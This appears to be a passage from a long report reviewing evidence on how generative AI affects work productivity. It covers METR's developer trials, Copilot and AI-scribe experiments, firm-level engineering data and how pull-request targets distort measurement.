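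The AI effect can make a technology look less successful than it was, but it can also be used to excuse failures, because almost any failed product leaves something behind. It helps to ask whether the part that survived was what vendors had promised. Configurators pass this test, since they still apply product rules to orders. Nokia's radio-design program doesn't, because engineers kept its graphical interface but gave up on its design rules. IntelliCorp, a leading vendor, is another doubtful case. *AI memories*, the recollections of someone who helped a competitor raise money, says that IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software.

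Expert systems are also a poor test of Gartner's hype cycle. The enthusiasm and the slump followed the curve, but the recovery happened largely inside products with other names. That is one of the exceptions Linden and Fenn allow, so it doesn't count as evidence against the curve.

### How far the analogy holds

Companies that use generative AI avoid much of the maintenance that XCON needed, because nobody has to write a rule for each situation. A company that uses a language model to answer questions about its products still has to keep the documents behind the answers up to date. That is a lot of work if half of the product details change each year, but ordinary staff can do it in plain language without a year's training. Unlike Digital, the company also has to check that a process built on a supplier's model still works when the supplier replaces that model.

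Losing sponsors is a danger mainly for systems that a company builds for itself. If a small team connects an AI agent to the firm's order system and then leaves, the people who take over may be in much the same position as Digital's first maintenance group. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft letters doesn't depend on such a team and can carry on after the official project closes.

Expert systems differ most from generative AI in the number and attitude of their users. Gill found that users' lack of acceptance was one of the main reasons for abandoning expert systems, and a later British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles. Generative AI already has far more users, some of whom are reluctant to work without it, so a lack of users does not explain any disappointment companies have with it.

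Expert systems also improved slowly and one task at a time. When Digital wanted a program to help its sales staff assemble orders, it needed a second system, XSEL, and more trained people to maintain it, although the task was closely related to XCON's. A general model can attempt both tasks, and a better version may improve both at once. A manager who dropped an expert system in 1990 because its rules were too limited could expect them to be much the same a year later. A decision to drop a generative AI tool because of its limited abilities can go out of date within months, but a better model will help less if the problem was that nobody was responsible for looking after the tool.

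Other precedents had different outcomes. Electrification eventually transformed factories, while IBM withdrew Watson for Oncology, its system for advising on cancer treatment. The history of expert systems gives good reason to expect that companies will abandon many of the AI systems they build for themselves, including some that work, but much less reason to expect that workers will stop using AI.

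## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

People sometimes keep using a tool that doesn't make them faster, so heavy use of AI doesn't prove a gain. Randomised trials test for a gain directly.

### Early trials in programming and customer support

The 56% time saving with GitHub Copilot comes from a single task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, with or without the tool. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the server was very basic and probably resembled many programs in the model's training data. The trial is therefore a poor guide to everyday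 programming.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before others. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed an estimated 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%.

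That range is wide for so many participants, partly because many developers complete no pull requests in a typical week, so their output varies a lot whatever tools they have. Another reason is that few people signed up at first. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised the share to 42.5%. Soon afterwards the control group began asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

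Becker and colleagues further object to counting pull requests because developers with an AI tool may split the same work into more, smaller ones. Cui and colleagues reply, in effect, that pull requests usually stay about the same size within one organisation. That is reasonable for 2022, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code, but less so for agents that write whole pull requests themselves.

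Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a 15% gain among 5,172 customer support agents, using a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later field experiment with a newer assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Support staff who had the assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, while customers wrote less. The difference persisted later in the chat, when the assistant no longer operated, so part of the gain came from a better start to the conversation, which a test of the assistant's suggestions alone would not have measured.

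### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR between February and June 2025, using real tasks and a measure that developers couldn't inflate by splitting up their work. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Developers recorded their screens and reported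 their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The participants completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, a difference of 43 percentage points. After the study, they believed that AI had saved them 20%, so their estimate had fallen by only four points after months of first-hand experience. For a task that takes two hours without AI, these percentages would correspond to an expected time of 91 minutes with AI, an actual time of 143 minutes, and a later estimate of 96 minutes.

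The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. Because the lower end is close to no effect, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is strong evidence that they didn't get the 24% time saving they had expected, or the 38% or 39% that outside experts had forecast.

The statistical adjustment behind the 19% made the measured slowdown smaller. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The adjustment corrected for this.

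Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so probably used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning them up.
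- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project did things.

These explanations are tentative, because 16 developers are too few to compare subgroups reliably. A lack of skill with AI doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody improved clearly over the first 30 to 50 hours. These results don't rule out learning over a year.

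Most of the five explanations would not apply to a programmer starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains in those cases. They also expected more reliable models to speed up developers like the ones they studied. The trial tested tools from early 2025 in one of the hardest settings for them, which limits its value as evidence that AI slows programmers down today.

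### Why the developers misjudged their speed

The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time those tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

Participants may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed partly because they couldn't compare times for the same task. Each did about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours, and did each one only once. Someone who finishes a bug fix with AI in 70 minutes doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 by hand. But a lack of information should make some people guess too high and others too low, so it doesn't explain why the average guess was 39 points too favourable to AI.

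The bias more likely arose because AI made the work feel easier. The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. If people judge speed partly by effort, easier work will seem faster. Lower effort would also be a sensible reason to keep using the tool, even if the work took longer. However, Becker and colleagues found the evidence on effort mixed and didn't include effort among their five explanations.

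Programmers don't always overestimate their gain from AI, so subtracting 40 points from their estimates would not reliably correct them. In the web-server trial, programmers estimated their gain at about 35% when it was 56%. Their estimate was fairly close to the 20% that METR's developers gave, although the first group had saved more than half its time and METR's had lost time. Two trials with different people and tools don't establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to doubt that a programmer's estimate contains much information about the size of the gain. The same doubt applies to METR's later survey of technical workers.

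Outside experts predicted the result no better than the developers. Becker and colleagues described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them more for more accurate forecasts, but both groups expected larger time savings than the developers did.

### Why METR's next experiment broke down

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the experiment's data were an unreliable measure of AI's current effect.

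| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025: 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates favour AI, but both intervals include zero. The change among the returning developers, from 19% more time with AI to 18% less in under a year, may be a large improvement, but the two intervals overlap slightly, and the six developers who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

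The larger problem is selection. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and many who did take part withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to join. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

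To see how this distorts the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four. All ten take 100 hours by hand and 62 with AI, a saving of 38%.

The developer dreads having to do the last four by hand, so submits only one of them to the experiment. The seven submitted tasks take 70 hours by hand and 56 with AI:

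(70 − 56) ÷ 70 = 20%

The coin flip still gives a fair estimate for those seven tasks, but that estimate is about half the developer's real saving. Recruiting more developers who choose tasks in this way won't correct it.

A second developer, for whom AI would save 60% of the time, might refuse to take part. The experiment would still show a saving of 20%, although the average for the two developers would be 49% if they did equal amounts of work.

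A third distortion arises after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The unfinished tasks were probably the slow ones, so leaving them out makes the recorded times for work without AI too short, and AI again looks less useful than it is.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If they counted the agent's running time as their own, the estimate understated the gain. Some produced work of different quality with AI, including different amounts of testing and documentation. If AI led them to skip tests, part of the measured time saving came from lower quality.

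METR (2026) judges that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. This assumes that people who expect larger gains from AI really do get larger gains. If their expectations were unrelated to their actual gains, refusing tasks because of those expectations would not bias the result. The assumption can hold despite the first trial, because people can be too optimistic about every task and still know which ones AI helps with most. The developer who avoided submitting tasks expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without could be badly wrong about both numbers and still be right that AI saves most of the time.

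METR's judgement is therefore reasonable, but nobody can calculate the size of the bias from the tasks developers submitted. Neither 18% nor 4% is a good estimate of AI's current effect on programmers. The breakdown of the experiment is evidence that many developers value AI, since they gave up paid work rather than go without it.

### Comparing a newer model with an older one

METR considered several ways around the problem. One was to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which stops developers from holding back particular tasks but gives AI enthusiasts even more reason not to take part. Another was to give everyone the same task.

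METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, gave all participants the same task and let them all use AI. It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run as fast as possible. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

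Participants have little reason to refuse such an experiment, and they can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Counting only the hours people actively work also avoids confusion about the time they spend on other things while an agent runs.

Because the experiment compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, it doesn't measure the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 already doubled a researcher's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes the researcher 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. If Opus 4.6 added nothing, the total is only 1.8 times. Speeding up a script also suits AI unusually well, because a model can run the program, see how long it took and try again, while much research has no such score.

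A natural experiment found no clear benefit from Fable 5 in ordinary programming. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 of these developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. When they had access to Fable 5, the share of their proposed code changes (pull requests) that were merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

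The share of pull requests accepted had little room to rise, because it was already 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the work was good.

The pull request counts are harder to dismiss. The same developers opened about as many per day during the ban (5.0) as before Fable 5 came out (4.8) or after it returned (5.2). But the counts don't measure how large or useful each change was, and Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's pilot. These data don't support a claim as strong as Hua's title, nor do they support expecting the pilot's factor of 1.8 in everyday programming.

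### Email, documents and meetings

The largest of these trials outside software development was in office work. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves over six months, using activity the programs logged automatically.

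Workers who received Copilot, whether or not they used it regularly, spent an average of 1.3 hours less on email each week than those without it. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time they had spent on email before. This estimate attributes the whole difference between the groups to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

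*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related analysis of over 6,000 workers, found that those with Copilot replied to as many conversations as their colleagues, and somewhat sooner, so the time saved doesn't seem to have come from neglecting email.

Few other changes were clear. Regular users seemed to finish documents 5% to 25% faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them. Time in meetings stayed the same, even though summarising meetings was the most common use of Copilot. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own but need other people to agree to shorten a meeting. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* raises another possibility, that better meetings led people to move more work into them.

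Several of the researchers work for Microsoft. The firms had volunteered to try the product early, so the participants may have been keener than average. The logs record how long people spent on email but not what they did with the time they saved. A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week, and it could be worth more than Copilot costs or nothing at all, depending on how people used the time.

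### Doctors' notes and the promised five minutes

Microsoft advertises that DAX Copilot saves five minutes per visit. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use DAX, a competing tool called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The two-month trial began in November 2024.

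Doctors with Nabla reduced the time they spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the reduction was 1.7%, but the interval runs from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the trial found no clear effect for DAX.

The time saved per note is small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note in the group using Nabla, an AI scribe, took 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a fall of 41 seconds. The control group also became 18 seconds faster, so the saving relative to that group was 23 seconds per note.

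The average note took less than five minutes to begin with, so even a doctor who stopped writing notes altogether would not have saved the advertised five minutes on this measure. At least some of that saving would have had to come from other parts of the visit.

Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, which lowers the average saving, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. Doctors with Nabla turned it on in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds in each (23 ÷ 0.295). The same calculation for DAX, using the most favourable end of its interval and assuming notes of similar length, gives about 75 seconds.

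Doctors in both AI groups nevertheless reported a lower workload and less exhaustion than the control group did. They knew which group they were in, and Lukac and colleagues say these findings need confirmation in larger trials. But as with METR's developers, a tool may make work less tiring without making it much faster, and a hospital might reasonably pay for that. It would also have to allow for mistakes, because doctors said the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns.

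Results from other hospitals are similar in size. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that AI note-taking cut documentation by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day in a randomised trial across several US states. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is roughly a minute per patient. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, also reports modest savings after comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used the tools with 6,770 who didn't, although the clinicians were not randomly assigned.

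### From a worker's gain to a firm's

Trials are the best evidence of what a tool does for the people and tasks studied. A hospital with doctors and software like UCLA's can expect to save seconds per note, and has good reason to doubt a promise of minutes. But most of these trials compare workers inside the same organisation, and workers with AI can do better than their colleagues without their employer gaining anything.

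Suppose two equally large support teams share a queue of 1,000 customer chats a day and handle 500 each. One team gets an AI tool that makes it 15% faster, so it now handles about 535 chats and leaves 465 for the other. A trial would correctly show that the first team handles 15% more than the second. The firm still handles 1,000 chats, because no more come in. Staff have some free time, but the firm gains only if it finds them other work, improves its service or pays for fewer hours. In software, the limit on output might be the time colleagues have to review code.

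Trials can also miss gains. In the Microsoft experiment, only about 12% of a typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot, so most teams had little chance to reorganise their work around it. Dillon and colleagues checked whether people changed their habits more when more of their coworkers had Copilot, and found few differences. They take this to mean that larger changes need time and a decision by the whole organisation. That may be right, but their trial can't confirm it, so an executive who expects a large gain from reorganisation is relying on a forecast.

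The average across firms is also a poor forecast for any one firm. Workers who received Copilot opened it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm that used it least and in 75% at the firm that used it most. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their industry or how they had worked before did. Dillon and colleagues could not observe the reasons, though training and management are plausible ones.

To measure a firm's gain by experiment, researchers would have to randomly assign the tool to some firms, or at least some separate divisions, and compare their output and costs with those of the rest. The companies in Cui and colleagues' study came closer to this by assigning some developers in whole teams. Going further would require many firms willing to wait for the tool, and Microsoft ended its experiment early once the control group wanted Copilot too.

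## Records of work inside companies

Few firms will go without an AI tool just to give researchers a comparison group. But software companies have detailed work records, which their tools log automatically as people write, review and release code. Researchers can use these records to follow work from the first line of code to the finished product, and developers can't distort the result by holding back tasks, as they did in METR's second experiment. However, people and firms choose when to adopt AI, so researchers have to construct a fair comparison.

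### From lines of code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work alone on a task and return a pull request.

Coding activity, measured in commits (saved bundles of related changes), rose by about 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% when they added a third kind of tool. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by only 30%.

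Demirer and colleagues estimated these effects by pairing each developer who adopted a tool with one who didn't. Both had made similar numbers of commits over the previous 12 weeks and were opening pull requests at the time of adoption. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy stretch of work, when their output would have risen anyway, so a comparison with less busy developers would exaggerate the gain.

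The comparison developer's data come from exactly one year earlier. Someone who adopted Claude Code in July 2025, for example, is matched with a developer who was similarly active in July 2024. The gap is there because a developer with no visible trace of AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. But the effects of other changes between the two years can be mistaken for effects of the tool.

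As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a lasting rise of 23%. Docker may help developers, but even if the whole rise reflects busy people trying new tools, it is much smaller than the 109% rise for interactive agents.

Total coding rose by much less than 180%. That figure is the sum of separate estimates for autocomplete (36%), interactive agents (109%) and autonomous agents (34%), and the autocomplete users adopted in 2022 while the agent users adopted in 2025. It is also an average of individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts for more than one who goes from 100 to 110. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised commits by 62% and autonomous agents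 by 7%.

The gains also became smaller as the work got closer to a finished product:

| What developers produced each week | Change with autocomplete | Change with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Part of the drop after the first row may be because AI writes longer code for the same job. That doesn't explain why pull requests rose by 65% but releases by only 20%. Delay may explain some of that gap, since code can take weeks or months to ship (Quartz, 2026). The release figures are less certain than the others because they cover only the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tools, and because the rise was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's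 interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, with smaller increases in Google's and Chrome's stores. But total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, didn't rise in any of the three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

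Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond the data. Download counts don't measure how much an app helps the few people who use it, and app stores don't include software that companies write for themselves. They also can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether more apps are competing for the same attention. Either way, a forecast of app use based on the growth in code would have been badly wrong.

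### Why more code leads to only a little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks, in which finished software needs both code and human work, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. If neither can easily replace the other, extra code is worth little without extra human work.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. At one or above, increasing one input alone can raise output without limit. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

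To see what that implies, let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the human work, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. Suppose they have equal weight, which is an illustration and not Demirer and colleagues' own estimate. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, so output is:

Y = (0.5 × A^-3 + 0.5 × H^-3)^(-1/3)

Now raise A to 2.8, the factor by which commits rose, and leave H at 1. Since 2.8^-3 is about 0.046:

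Y = (0.023 + 0.5)^(-1/3) = 1.24

Output rises by 24%. Doubling A to 5.6 adds less than two percentage points. As A grows, its term shrinks toward zero, so output can't exceed 0.5^(-1/3) = 1.26, a gain of 26%.

The version that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their data has a stage for each row of the table above. At each stage, a 1% increase in input from the previous stage initially raises output by 0.75%. If autocomplete raises lines of code by 228%, this version predicts 54% more files and 9% more releases, close to the measured 51% and 10%. By the same formula, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%.

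The close fit only weakly supports the model, because the researchers chose its two parameters to match five measurements and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They call the exercise suggestive. The general prediction that gains shrink towards the finished product is better supported, since it held for both kinds of tool in the table, with one small exception for autocomplete.

The 26% limit in the example applies only while H stays fixed, but developers who spend less time writing can spend more time reviewing. Suppose a developer used to divide the day equally between the two. If AI makes writing 2.8 times as productive, the best division is about 32% writing and 68% reviewing, and output rises by 52%. As writing gets even faster, the gain approaches 152%. This assumes that the developer can move time from writing to reviewing and is as good at reviewing as before.

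AI can also do some of the human work, or write code that needs less checking. If it made the human work 20% more productive while A rose to 2.8, output would rise by 47%, even if the developer didn't reallocate any time. Interactive agents already help with some later stages, and they raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts when fitted to autocomplete. The limit on output also depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited A would double output, and at 0.75 it would multiply output by eight. The model is a good reason not to extrapolate from faster coding, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on what AI can add.

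### Finished work at 718 firms

Public projects on GitHub may be a poor guide to companies, where most code is private and colleagues usually check each other's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used about 300 million records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work.

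Chen and Stratton treated the firms' different adoption dates as a staggered rollout. They argue that the dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. The argument is reasonable, but a firm with slow approvals may also be slow to change in other ways.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The older coding assistants had smaller effects, of which only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

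Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that teams completed and put into use, and the whole projects or features they completed. Neither count rose significantly. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether tasks had become larger instead, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

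This is the best evidence so far that firms lose much of the gain from faster coding before it becomes finished work, though they may not lose all of it. The data are compatible with a 10% rise in finished work, which many software companies would be very pleased with. If finished work rose by 12%, that would be about half the 23% rise in pull requests. The estimates for pull requests and finished work both cover everyone at a firm that bought the tool, so they probably understate the effect on regular users.

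Chen and Stratton attribute the loss under agents to code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra reviewing took time from other work. These results make review a likely bottleneck but don't show that it accounts for the whole gap. When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of the research, it suggested that teams may also be waiting for design decisions, spending the time they save on more testing, or using AI mostly for low-priority bugs.

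Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, so there is no clear evidence that firms used the gain to employ fewer people. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but engineering staff could still have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

The data in this version end in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for less than a year. A November update extends them to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Woodruff, a software developer, sees the update as further evidence that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it.

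Figures from Faros AI, another seller of tracking software, show a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 data, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, while review time rose by 91%. Those teams may have differed from the others before they had AI, so the 21% isn't a reliable estimate of AI's effect. But the gap between pull requests and tasks is a good reason not to treat pull requests as finished work.

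### The company that ordered twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company gave its engineers twelve months to double their productivity using AI. The company's official measure was the number of merged pull requests per person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable for AI to raise output, because the company paid for AI tools without limiting their use and had many new projects.

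The announcement had little immediate effect, and the company approached its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the estimated gain was larger for those who had used it more. The size of AI's contribution is uncertain because estimates of the average gain from adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates isn't statistically significant.

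The quarter of developers who used AI most opened about three times as many pull requests as before. Average users opened 5% to 26% more, and light users opened no more than before. AI didn't necessarily cause these differences, because a developer with a lot to build will both use AI more and open more pull requests. The gain was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, not clearly different from zero). This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on large, established projects in early 2025.

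Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by automating more reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI system rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

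The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat, which is reassuring but limited evidence that quality did not collapse. Because the total number of pull requests grew, developers were still making about 1.4 times as many reverts. Counting reverts also leaves out undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to change later.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI caused the whole rise from 21 to 44 pull requests per developer per month, April's spending comes to about $37 per extra pull request. If AI multiplied output by 1.5, it comes to about $58. Either amount is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, provided that the extra pull requests are useful and don't take much longer to review.

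### When a measure becomes a target

Before June 2025, the company's developers had little reason to care how many pull requests they opened, so the number was a rough guide to how much work they did. Once management set a target, developers could reach it by splitting one change into three. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are trying to meet a target for it, and mandates give them a strong reason to try.

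*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports four checks for this:

- Output rose when each developer started using AI, not when management announced the target.
- The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller.
- New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance.
- Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

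Together, these make it unlikely that deliberate gaming explains most of the rise. But the check on pull request size is weaker than it looks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites evidence that AI writes wordier code than people do, so a developer could split up the work and still submit longer pull requests.

A measure can also lose its meaning without anyone cheating. In early 2025, colleagues reviewed about nine in ten of the company's pull requests. By April 2026, almost a third had no human review. The company still counted merged pull requests, but merging one required less human checking. Easier approval also helped the company reach its target.

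Other counts have the same weakness. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) compared the volume of code to "a canary in a coal mine", a useful warning but a bad basis for judging performance. Counting completed tasks comes closer to measuring what customers want, but a manager under pressure can raise that count by splitting tasks, as easily as a developer can split pull requests. A company that wants to know what AI adds should therefore keep at least one measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay or standing, such as a careful monthly review of a few randomly chosen changes.

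Pull requests may become less useful to researchers too. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Some projects have turned pull requests off, and Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool that lets developers review and add changes inside a conversation with an agent. If these practices spread, the number of pull requests could fall while the amount of software rises.

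### Practice or better models

How much a company can expect to gain next year depends partly on why the gains have grown. If they grew because developers had more practice, the company has to give its developers time to learn, but if they grew because the models got better, new users should benefit as soon as they switch.

Microsoft's rollout of command-line coding agents gives little evidence that gains keep growing with practice. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's engineers as they began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take typed instructions. They used the output of engineers who had neither tool to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). These engineers already had Copilot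 in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from older AI tools.

The gain was 29% in February 2026 and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. The benefit therefore outlasted the agents' novelty, but four months of practice didn't visibly increase it. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one, but they probably also coded more in the weeks of heavy use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and report a larger gain for GitHub's tool than for Claude Code (25% against 11%), so that comparison in particular needs independent confirmation.

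At the company with the doubling target, the evidence that practice increases the gain from AI is also weaker than it first appears. The estimated gain grows with the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated, but productive developers accumulate code faster. When the study instead tracks developers by months since they started using AI, the average gain levels off after the first month. By then, the heaviest users were already producing far more than before. So using AI a lot seems to matter more than having used it for a long time.

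Demirer and colleagues give stronger evidence that better models increase the gains from AI. They followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on commits was roughly steady while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The first users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same throughout 2022, showed no such increase despite months of practice.

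Yet later improvements in the models have not had a clear effect. Besides studying the 19-day loss of Fable 5, Hua compared developers' work in the week before and the week after each of several model upgrades in 2026. Over five upgrades, the share of pull requests merged within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), though, as in the Fable 5 comparison, that share had little room to rise. The number merged per week has no such limit, and over six upgrades it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

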